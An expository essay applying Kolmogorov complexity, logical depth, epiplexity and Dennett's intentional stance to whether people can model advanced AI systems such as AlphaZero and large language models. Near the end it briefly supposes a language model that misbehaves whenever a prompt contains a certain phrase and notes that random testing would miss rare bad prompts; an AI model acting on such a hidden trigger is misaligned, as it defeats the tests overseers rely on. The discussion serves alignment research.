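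A model's length in bits is an unreliable guide to whether a person will understand it. Even a small model can be hard to follow. A nonlinear formula with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, and in one study academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a simple regression with one variable. Conversely, one computer model of working memory contains thousands of simulated neurons, yet researchers can make sense of it by thinking about a few brain areas instead.

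Small models predict well when the modeller knows what to leave out. Dubova and colleagues report little evidence that complex models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or what will happen to fragile families. Very large models have nevertheless brought progress in protein folding and climate forecasting. Leaving out the wrong things can also harm later research. In one computer simulation, scientists who chose their experiments at random developed better models than those who used a faulty model to choose them.

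Dubova and colleagues also describe how people can benefit from a model too large to hold in mind, by training it first and then compressing it. In several studies, simple models derived from a large one were as accurate as the original, whereas simple models trained directly on the data missed useful structure. Psychologists used a similar approach on the Moral Machine dataset, which contains about 40 million moral decisions. They fitted a large machine-learning model to the decisions and then used it to improve a much simpler theory of moral judgement, so they had to remember only the theory. This approach works only if a small model is accurate enough for the purpose, and for some systems there may not be one.

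## Is the limit the length of the description or the time needed to run it?

Step 4 of the argument includes advanced AI systems among those whose K exceeds the modeller's capacity. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is hard to fit into this step because its minimal description may be short enough for a specialist to learn, even though nobody could use that description to work out the program's next move.

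In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero no knowledge of chess except the rules. Its neural network, which started with random weights, took in a board position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program played against itself, choosing each move with a search that simulated the continuations the network rated as promising. Training adjusted the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. After 700,000 of these adjustments, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

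The trained network has tens of millions of weights, but the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Anyone who reruns the same training code in exactly the same way gets the same weights, so

K(weights) ≤ length of (rules + training code + random seeds) + c,

where a random seed is a short number from which a program generates all its apparently random choices, and c is a small constant. If the rules, the code and the software they rely on compress to one megabyte, then K is at most about 8 million bits. By the earlier rough estimate, a specialist could devote tens of millions of bits to one system, so this recipe would fit. It would hardly be any longer if the network had a thousand times as many weights.

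The bound holds only if rerunning the training produces exactly the same weights. AlphaZero trained on more than 5,000 processors at once, and small differences in timing could have changed which games reached the network first. A recipe for the exact weights would have to record the effects of those differences. Training used about 2.9 billion positions, so if recording the choice of each one took 20 bits, the record would take about 57 billion bits, more than the file of weights itself. Without that record, the recipe would presumably produce an equally strong player with different weights.

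Even a perfect description of AlphaZero would not help a person predict its moves, because running it by hand would take too long. The network has at least 10 million weights, so a person who had them all and did one multiplication per second without a break would need nearly four months to evaluate a single position. AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second and had a minute for each move, so working out one move by hand would take around 1.5 million years.

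A perfect chess player might have an even shorter description. The minimax method follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. A short program could do this in principle and would never play worse than AlphaZero, but no computer could finish the calculation.

### Closed systems and open ones

Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) makes the same point about any closed, deterministic system. He was answering the claim that an AI cannot improve itself without outside information, because its Kolmogorov complexity cannot increase. In one of his examples, a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner after a fixed number of generations. The winner may be extremely intricate, but its K is no larger than the length of the program. In another, a 400-bit program simulates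 a universe in which a civilisation spreads across galaxies, and the whole history still has a K of at most 400 bits.

K can grow a little in a closed system because, as with the digits of π, the description has to specify how far to run the program. That takes about 80 bits after 10²⁴ steps. This increase doesn't depend on how capable the system has become. A few million random changes to the simulated organisms would greatly increase K and probably kill most of them.

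Yudkowsky's examples assume almost unlimited computing power, and he accepts that an AI on a laptop might be far more limited. But the examples show that step 4 cannot depend on the claim that a more advanced system must have a longer minimal description.

But most current AI systems are not closed. The recipe for a language model includes its training text, which people wrote and which no short program is known to generate. Developers can compress this text with the prediction-based method that Morris and colleagues used, but with the partly trained network predicting each batch before training on it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Requential Coding* that the compressed version must still include everything unpredictable in the text, even after the network has stopped learning from it.

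According to a published scaling law that Finzi and colleagues use, this unpredictable part is about 2.4 bits per token. If developers trained a model the size of Mistral Large 4 on ten trillion tokens, the text alone would take 2.4 × 10¹³ bits. The model's weights file would take only 1.7 × 10¹³ bits, so the recipe would give no better bound than the file.

Qiu and colleagues get much shorter descriptions by giving up the exact text. A student network generates candidate texts, and a teacher network trained on real text selects which of them the student trains on next. Anyone with the same seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only needs to list which ones were selected. The list is short because it uses bits only where the teacher and the student disagree. For language models trained with an efficient balance of model size and data, the description took nearly one bit per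 parameter. At that rate, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would need about 10¹² bits, still a thousand times Landauer's estimate of everything an adult retains.

This description reproduces the student, so it puts no bound on the K of the teacher's weights. It can also be very slow to produce. If the two networks' predictions for a batch differ by 100 bits, one standard method has to generate about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to find a suitable one. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated how long the descriptions would be without writing them out.

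### Measures that count computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so researchers have proposed other measures that include it. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a time-penalised complexity, usually written

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t),

where the minimum is over all programs p that print x, |p| is the length of p in bits, and t is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to Kt as making the program one bit longer.

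The logarithm makes sense for someone searching for a program. Suppose the searcher runs all programs side by side and gives each one half as much time as it gives a program one bit shorter. The search will find x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. Kt is also computable, unlike K, because once the search has found one program that prints x, only a finite number of combinations of program and running time could give a lower value.

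For someone who already has the program and wants its output, the penalty for running time is far too small. A run of 10²⁴ steps, probably more than AlphaZero's training needed, adds only 80 bits, and a run of 10¹²⁰ steps would add about 400.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, proposed in 1988, measures running time as the number of steps that the fastest of the nearly shortest programs takes to produce x. The definition allows programs a few bits longer than the shortest because otherwise an object could look deep when its shortest program is slow but a slightly longer one is fast. A string of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program prints digits stored inside it. AlphaZero's weights are deep if the training recipe is close to their minimal description and no program of similar length is much faster. That seems likely, but nobody can confirm it without knowing K.

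Finzi and colleagues proposed a third measure, epiplexity, for observers with limited computing time. It applies to a source of data rather than to a single string. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and give a probability to every possible output X of the source, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can use, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks like noise to the observer. Both can change when T changes.

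For a source of coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and nearly all the information is entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that almost the same is true of a secure pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has a small K because the generator and the seed describe it completely, but it looks like noise to an observer without the seed.

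Finzi and colleagues do not give an epiplexity figure for AlphaZero. Strictly, the epiplexity would be a property of the games the network learned from, and the weights would store the structure it found in them. They argue that the computation itself created this information, since AlphaZero started with only the rules and a learning method. For an observer with enough time to run minimax, the epiplexity would be small again.

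| Measure | A million coin tosses | "01" repeated 500,000 times | AlphaZero's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | About a million bits | Very small | At most the length of the recipe |
| Levin's Kt | About 20 bits more than K | About 20 bits more than K | At most about 80 bits more than the recipe |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Probably high |
| Epiplexity (of the source) | Very small | Very small | Probably large, unless the observer has enormous computing power |

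### Why less time can require a longer model

Chess players use tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The tables take up more than 16 terabytes, although a short program could regenerate them from the rules. The program would be enough for someone with plenty of time, but it is too slow for a player who wants the answer during a game, who needs the tables instead. An exact model may therefore have to be much longer when there is less time to run it.

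Finzi and colleagues found signs of the same exchange in cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at each step. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values have eight possible combinations, so eight binary digits specify the whole rule.

The team trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither length nor running time explains these differences.

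In a second experiment with rule 54, the models had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some gave the final state directly, while others first wrote out intermediate states. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their descriptions grew longer as they improved. Finzi and colleagues think they were learning to recognise moving patterns and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out intermediate states suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. They had probably learned the rule and were applying it repeatedly.

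A model may also need to be longer than the process it predicts if the modeller cannot see all the inputs. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then add clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues to the culprit. In another test, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five of the 32 starting cells from a model that had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. As they hid more cells, the computing power the model needed to predict as well as possible grew exponentially, and so did the number of starting states it might have had to consider. The epiplexity also grew. Someone who studies an AI system without seeing all of its input has a similar problem.

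Access to the code can remove much of this difficulty. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) uses the example of a program that simulates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover how they behave, but if it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply. The learner still needs enough time to run the code, and a person does not have enough time to run AlphaZero's training recipe.

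### Processes without a shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without tracing every day of its orbit. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only general way to learn the outcome is to run it step by step. Irreducibility is a limit on running time, and it can apply to a system whose rules fit on one line.

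Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for some systems. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, can carry out any computation, so no method can answer every question about its long-term future. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed for perfect play in a generalised form of chess grows exponentially with the size of the board.

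These proofs cover whole families of cases, but individual cases can be easy. An empty grid in the Game of Life stays empty. The chess result doesn't prove anything about the ordinary board, which has a fixed size. Researchers believe that working backwards from a later state of rule 30 is hard, but nobody has proved it. Secure pseudorandom generators also depend on the unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

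Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is a much broader conjecture that, above a low threshold, systems generally perform computations as sophisticated as any can be. If so, irreducibility would be common in nature. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram argues that brains can manage in such a world because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let a brain predict some of what the system will do without simulating every detail. Concepts and words capture some of these pockets. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can contain millions of patterns that work like concepts but mostly have no names.

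Wolfram suggests that a brain with a thousand times as many neurons might hold more of these pockets in mind and model the world more precisely. It still could not predict an irreducible process without running it. Larger brains tend to have larger working memories, and Wolfram thinks our small working memory is one reason people cannot run programs in their heads. So a bigger brain would raise the limits on both memory and calculation without removing either.

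Some people extend this reasoning to AI by analogy with ecosystems. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems are irreducible because their many parts affect one another and can create conditions that never existed before. An advanced AI system acting in a complicated environment would resemble an ecosystem in these respects, so on this view, the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in that environment.

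The comparison is plausible, but it does not prove anything about a particular AI system. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so anyone with the weights, the input and a suitable computer can calculate the output in a known time. The argument is stronger for long chains of actions, where each action changes the system's next situation and the modeller does not know how the environment will respond.

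People who make this comparison concede that aggregates can remain predictable. An ecologist may not know which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but can still estimate the mix of species in the whole forest. The same people add that such predictions are usually limited, often to whether something will rise or fall. An exception is the prediction that most sexually reproducing species will have about equal numbers of male and female offspring.

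Finzi and colleagues observed something similar in the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. They trained a language model to predict the system's state far in the future. Knowing the starting point barely improved the model's predictions, but the model still learned a reasonable approximation of how often the system visits each region in the long run.

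### Step 1 with limits on memory and time

The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is never smaller than K(x), and it falls towards K(x) as t increases. With a limit on time, step 1 becomes:

*A modeller with n bits of memory and time for t steps cannot use an exact model of x if Kᵗ(x) is greater than n.*

Here x contains the answers the modeller needs, and the n bits must also hold any intermediate results. Like the original, this step is almost a matter of definition, and it also leaves out the time needed to find the program. A long pseudorandom string may come from a fast, short program with a 128-bit seed, but trying every seed at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

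Step 2 still holds and becomes easier to satisfy. Any system with a K above n also has a Kᵗ above n, and Kᵗ can also exceed n for systems such as AlphaZero that have a short but slow description. Whether a particular system meets the condition remains an empirical question, since somebody might find a short, fast program for it.

Step 3 holds only as the claim that a modeller over the limit must leave something out, and even then the modeller can sometimes use a machine to run the full model. AlphaZero played its matches on a single computer with four specialised processors. Someone with an identical computer, the same weights and the same seeds could learn its next move by running a copy. But the copy would produce the move no sooner than AlphaZero itself, and the person would have to know the position beforehand.

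Step 4 still holds in a different form, in which whether an AI system is beyond a modeller depends on which of its actions the modeller wants to predict and how soon. A large number of weights is not enough to show that a system is beyond the modeller, because the weights may have a short recipe, but even a short recipe may take too long to run. This change does not strengthen step 5, because limits on time also affect people who study the weather or the economy, and those subjects already have their own fields.

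## How accurate can a model that is too small be?

A modeller whose capacity is smaller than K has to leave something out, but the size of K does not determine how much accuracy the model loses. Three numbers are enough to predict the pressure of a litre of air, whereas 800 bits are almost never enough to reproduce 1,000 fair coin flips without error.

### The fewest errors for a given number of bits

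Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the lowest error rate that a description of a given length can achieve. Suppose 800 bits are available to describe 1,000 flips of a fair coin. The obvious method is to store 800 of the flips and guess the other 200. About half of the guesses will be wrong, so the error rate is about 10 per cent. The best possible method gets about 3.1 per cent of the flips wrong.

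A small example shows how a method can beat the obvious one. Group the flips in threes and store one bit per group, the majority result. The modeller then guesses that all three flips came out that way. The guess is right for three heads or three tails, and wrong about one flip in each of the other six combinations, so on average a quarter of the flips are wrong. Storing one flip in three and guessing the others would get a third of them wrong. Methods that work on longer groups do better still, and for very long strings of fair flips the limit is

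R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D)).

Here D is the share of flips the modeller gets wrong, up to one half, R(D) is the smallest number of bits it must store per flip, and H is the binary entropy.

The formula comes from a count much like the one behind step 1. Each description leads to one guess at the whole string. The guess is good enough only for strings that differ from it in at most a share D of places, and for n flips there are about 2^(nH(D)) of these. There are 2ⁿ strings in all, so covering them takes at least 2^(n(1 − H(D))) descriptions, or n(1 − H(D)) bits. Shannon proved that methods very close to this limit exist if the string is long enough.

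| Bits stored, as a share of the flips | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate from storing some flips and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 45% |

A modeller therefore loses little accuracy when a system's description is slightly too large to hold, even if the behaviour is pure coin flips, but does barely better than guessing when the description is far too large. By the earlier rough estimates, Mistral Large 4 could store about 50,000 times as many bits as a specialist could devote to one system. If all of those bits were coin flips, the best model the specialist could hold would get 49.7 per cent of them wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

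Fair coin flips are the hardest case because they have no pattern to exploit. A modeller needs about 531 bits to describe 1,000 fair flips with 10 per cent of them wrong. If 900 of the flips are heads, a modeller can reach the same accuracy by guessing heads every time, without storing anything about the order.

### Separating structure from noise

A description of the lopsided coin's tosses can also be divided into structure and noise. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) uses a similar coin to explain two-part descriptions. The first part gives the number of heads, 900, which takes about 10 bits because the number could be anything from 0 to 1,000. The second part gives the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with 900 heads, which takes about 464 bits because there are about 2⁴⁶⁴ of them.

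The total is 474 bits, less than half the length of the sequence. If the flips have no other pattern, K is almost certainly close to this total for anyone who already knows how many flips there were. The 10 bits encode the only regularity, and the other 464 bits are noise.

A model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and picking out x from its |S| members takes log₂|S| bits. Together, these two parts describe x exactly, so their total length cannot be much less than K(x). A good model keeps the first part short and the total close to K(x). The set that contains only x also gives a total close to K(x), but as Semenov and colleagues point out, that model includes the random peculiarities of x.

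In a 1974 talk, Kolmogorov proposed a function that shows how much a model of each size can achieve:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

The Kolmogorov structure function, h_x(α), is the number of bits needed to pick out x once the modeller has chosen the best model that fits in α bits. For the lopsided coin, the values are roughly as follows.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the sequence | Total |
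|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 flips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 900 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| 900 heads, and 100 bits about their order | 110 | 364 | 474 |
| The exact sequence | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The first 10 bits of the model shorten the second part by 536 bits. Each further bit shortens it by only one, because it just moves a detail from the second part to the first. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) connects the function to lossy image compression, which also requires choosing which details to discard.

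Sophistication is the length of the shortest model that brings the total down to about K(x), so it is about 10 bits for the lopsided coin. Moshe Koppel, who introduced the term in the 1980s, described it as the least planning that must have gone into producing the string. It is low for the alternating string 0101 and for fair coin flips, whose structure is just "any sequence of this length". Semenov and colleagues quote a survey that uses the example of the *Mona Lisa*, where the structure would describe the painting "up to brush strokes". Researchers have defined sophistication in several ways, and according to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), one version can be much larger than the version based on sets.

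A modeller who omits the noise may lose nothing when predicting new cases. The 464 bits that identify one sequence don't help predict the next 1,000 flips of the same coin. Including the noise can even make predictions worse, a problem known as overfitting. Shalizi explains in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* that a model that reproduces every feature of its data will also reproduce quirks that do not recur.

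Gao, Li and Vitányi, in *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, tested the idea on a program that recognised one person's handwriting. The program recorded each character as a series of points along the pen stroke. If the points are too close together, the model includes accidental wobbles, and if they are too far apart, it confuses different characters. They chose the spacing that gave the shortest combined description of the model and its errors, which also worked best in experiments. They got the same result when they chose the number of hidden units for a small neural network that modelled a robot arm.

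### Noise in a gas

A litre of air can be described in two parts, like the lopsided coin, but the description is far longer. The first part gives the pressure, volume, temperature and mixture of gases, and the laws the gases obey, which might take a few thousand bits. The second part picks out the actual state of the molecules from all the states that fit the first part. Quantum mechanics limits how many distinct states there are, and the measured entropy of air implies that the second part would take about 8 × 10²³ bits, or 34 per molecule.

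No human could hold the second part, but few people would have any use for it. The first part implies that almost exactly half of the molecules are in the left half of the container at any moment, typically to within one part in 100 billion. Individual molecules behave unpredictably, but there are so many that their deviations nearly cancel. In his 1988 paper on logical depth, which Semenov and colleagues quote, Bennett lists a gas, a perfect crystal and a random sequence as "intuitively trivial".

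So a K far above n may be harmless. If the excess is noise, as in a gas, a small model can contain every regularity. But if a system's sophistication is greater than n, a small model cannot contain all the regularities, and the modeller loses information that a larger mind could use for prediction. The argument for AI alignment shows that people cannot model AI systems well only if the second case, or something close to it, holds.

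### When the regularities do not fit

In the worst cases, a model that is slightly too small is almost useless. The structure function can have nearly any shape, as long as the total description length (the model plus the bits needed to identify the string from it) never rises as longer models are allowed. For example, there is a string of a million digits whose total stays at about a million bits for every model shorter than 400,000 bits, then drops to 500,000. A modeller with 300,000 bits can do little better than memorise 300,000 of the digits and treat the rest as random. A modeller with slightly more than 400,000 bits can describe a set small enough that another 100,000 bits would identify the string.

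It is easy to prove that some strings have no good short model, but extremely hard to produce one. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show that when a string is drawn at random from a distribution with a short description, that distribution is almost always a good model of the string. They also prove that for any short program that uses random numbers, the chance that its output has no model of at most α bits that fits to within α bits is about 2^(−α), apart from a factor that grows fairly slowly with the length of the string. They regard it as a philosophical question whether such strings ever appear in the real world.

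Finzi and colleagues add that when a string does have high sophistication, the running time of its best program grows faster than any computable function of that sophistication. No natural process is likely to have run that long.

This seems to imply that brains and neural networks have low sophistication, which would help a modeller with unlimited time. But if the laws of physics and many chance events produced a person's brain, those laws could count as its structure, and every accident of evolution and of the person's life would count as noise. Some of those accidents matter a great deal to someone who wants to predict what that person will do next. Nor could anyone work out the person's behaviour by running the laws forward from the beginning.

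Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way of adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication does not fix this, because it makes the sophistication of every string tiny. A short program that runs any other program and stops it when time runs out can serve as the "structure" of every string, which leaves everything specific to the string in the second part. This is one reason to prefer epiplexity, their measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing time can find in a source of data.

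### Which kind are neural networks and brains?

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues add up the bits needed to encode each batch of data just before a neural network learns from it, then subtract the bits the fully trained network would need to encode the same data. The difference is a rough measure of how much the network has learned. It is large only when the network keeps improving for a long time, as with rule 54.

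Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all the natural data tested with a more rigorous version of this method. Web text had the most structure, followed by records of chess games. In a collection of small images, more than 99 per cent of the information was random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels.

A small fraction of a very large dataset can still be too much for a person to remember. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for the amount of structure in a dataset from the rate at which networks improve with more data. A published scaling law for language puts the unpredictable part of text at 2.4 bits per token, or 2.4 × 10¹² bits in a trillion tokens. Using that law, the formula gives roughly 10¹¹ bits of structure in the same trillion tokens. This is about 100 times Landauer's estimate of everything an adult retains, and more than 1,000 times the memory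 a specialist could devote to one system.

The estimate of 10¹¹ bits is rough and probably too high. It comes from the simpler of the two methods Qiu and colleagues used, which subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not itself a guaranteed bound. This method usually gives results several times higher than their student-and-teacher method. But even a tenth of 10¹¹ bits would not fit in the modeller's mind. The earlier figure of about 10¹² bits, which describes a network the size of Mistral Large 4 rather than its training text, would not fit either.

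Available estimates therefore suggest that a large language model has learned more regularities than one person can hold, although a much shorter description that runs just as fast might exist. But a person may not need all of these regularities. A trillion tokens cover medicine, football, tax law and thousands of other subjects, and someone who wants to predict how a model will answer tax questions can ignore most of those subjects. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes only about 12.5 million bits.

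Less is known about brains, because the same method requires a record of the learner's predictions throughout training, which researchers cannot easily get from a person. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so inherited instructions account for at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, taking the cells that read them as given. The rest of the information in a brain comes from experience and chance. The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse measures how finely a synapse can vary, so it includes both structure and noise.

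Better experiments may narrow these estimates, but no general procedure can replace the experiments. Sophistication cannot be much greater than K, so Chaitin's theorem also rules out proving that any particular string's sophistication is much above his threshold L. *Meaningful Information* reports that no algorithm, even one given each string's K, can estimate the sophistication of every string to within the string's length divided by ten times the logarithm of that length. For a string of a million digits, this margin would be about 5,000 bits.

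A modeller can at least approach the structure function from above. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* describes a search much like Shen's for K, but it keeps the smallest set found so far that contains x. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that this search eventually reaches the true value, though again nobody can tell when it has.

Shalizi concludes that there is no real way to apply sophistication to actual systems. He calls using file-compression software to estimate complexity "simply a confused idea". Even if a compressed file were as short as K, one could not tell from its size how much of it is structure. Shalizi prefers to give up exact description and measure how much information the best statistical model needs for prediction.

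### Average error and worst-case error

All the error rates so far count every mistake equally. Shalizi explains that a modeller also needs a loss function, which measures how bad each wrong prediction is. The choice of loss function can matter more than the number of bits available.

Suppose a table lists 1,000 cases, of which 999 are harmless and one is a catastrophe. A model that always predicts "harmless" takes almost no space and is 99.9 per cent accurate, but it is wrong about the only case that matters. Identifying that case would take only about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and almost any modeller has room for that. The small model fails because scoring it by its number of errors gives the modeller little reason to use those bits.

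Suppose one case in 1,000 is a catastrophe, and that failing to predict it costs a million pounds while any other mistake costs one pound. A model that misses only the catastrophe is 99.9 per cent accurate, but it loses an average of £1,000 per case. A model that predicts the catastrophe but raises 50 false alarms is only 95 per cent accurate, and it loses an average of five pence per case.

The average also depends on how often each case comes up. If circumstances change so that half of all cases are the catastrophic one, the first model's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent, even though neither the model nor the table has changed. This is rarely a problem when modelling a gas, because no single molecule has much effect on the pressure, but a single decision by a person or an AI system can have a very large effect.

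A modeller who cannot accept any errors gains nothing from approximation. Recording 1,000 fair coin flips without error takes 1,000 bits, while 800 bits are enough for someone who can accept about 31 errors. Most modellers can tolerate many small mistakes but not mistakes in a few dangerous cases, so how many bits they need depends on whether those cases have a pattern.

One short rule covers all the bad prompts if a language model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, but the modeller must list them one by one if they have nothing in common. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits to specify, so a specialist with room for 7 × 10⁷ bits could list about 45,000 of them if it stored nothing else. Someone would also have to find those prompts, and tests on a random sample would miss nearly all of them if they were rare.

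## When is it enough to describe a system by its goals?

Someone who throws a brick at a person can predict that the person will duck. The thrower only needs to know that the person can see the brick and doesn't want to be hit. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Real Patterns* (1991), nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the optic nerve to the muscles.

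When people use a small model of a mind, it is usually a description of what the mind wants and knows. Such a description needs only a tiny fraction of the bits in any estimate of what it takes to describe a brain or a large neural network. If it also predicts what people care about, step 3 of the argument is less worrying than it sounds, because a modeller with little capacity would already have a good approximate model.

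### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, which is the best way to predict how a rock will slide down a slope. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what its designers built it to do, as most people do with their computers. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs.

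*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's work to AI, explains how a modeller can work out someone's beliefs without storing a list of everything they have seen. Suppose people in a pub are discussing AI while a television shows a football match. Those who care about AI but not football will learn more from the conversation than from the match, while the reverse is true of football fans. So a modeller who knows what people want can often guess what they know.

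When the three stances disagree, the physical stance is the most reliable and the intentional stance the least, but the physical stance usually takes too much calculation. The best choice therefore depends on the modeller. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human action from physics, and who would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans than people need to attribute them to a thermostat. He thought the Martians would still miss a real pattern.

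### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's test is that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing them in full, whether or not anyone can find that description. He illustrated it with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the rows together formed five black bars. He then added random errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. This is a two-part description, with the bars as structure and the exceptions as noise.

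A pattern can pass this test even when it is very noisy. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions one at a time would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the picture itself takes. A more efficient code can specify them all together in about 725 bits, so the rule for the bars still saves well over 100 bits, though it would save nothing if half the dots were wrong.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who can both get rich by betting on what comes next, even though they predict it differently. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in Jones's errors and makes fewer mistakes, but has to work much harder for each prediction.

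Dennett's most extreme example is a chess-playing computer built inside Conway's Game of Life. The game's rule fits into a short paragraph, and you can predict the future perfectly by applying it to every cell. But one estimate for the size of a similar machine is 10¹³ cells, so the starting state alone could take 10¹³ bits. Predicting a single chess move could mean following all those cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might damage the machine, but they would save a vast amount of memory and calculation.

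### Goals that shorten a description

Not every pattern in behaviour calls for a goal. The alternating string 0101 has a very short description, and nobody gains anything by adding that it wants to alternate. Yudkowsky proposed a test based on the length of a message. Suppose one person has to tell another everything a system did. Mentioning a goal is worthwhile if

bits for the goal + bits for the competence + bits for the behaviour, given both

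is less than the length of the best message that mentions no goal. Competence here means how reliably the system gets what it wants. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads". So does a random-looking series of 30 tosses. Somebody could claim that a mind wanted exactly that series, but stating the want would take the same 30 bits as the series.

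A car journey can pass the test. Suppose a driver goes through 40 junctions with three choices at each, so that a list of the turns takes about 63 bits. Telling someone with a map that the driver is going to the airport takes 10 bits if there are about 1,000 likely destinations. If the driver always takes the quickest route, that person can work out every turn from the map. If the driver goes wrong at four junctions and each time continues by the quickest route from there, the corrections take about 23 more bits, and stating the error rate takes about three. The total is 36 bits, a little over half the length of the list. This is a conditional length, since it assumes that the other person already has the map and knows how to find a route.

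Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. A device description gives the system's output for each input directly. An agent description gives a goal, and the outputs follow from pursuing it. Anyone can describe any system in either way, so the formula compares how well the two kinds of description account for what the system did:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

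M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, with more weight on the goals that the observer considered more likely beforehand. M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. The formula assumes that agent and device were equally likely beforehand. A probability of p corresponds to a code of log₂(1/p) bits, so the system is probably an agent if the agent descriptions give the shorter code. Each bit of difference doubles the odds.

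Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move according to its previous move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, so specifying a reaction to every one takes 48 bits. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons with some rate of mistakes, and naming the balloon takes 2 bits. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, so they were testing only which description fitted better. The table gives their results converted to bits.

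| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 (133 if the goal cannot change) |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

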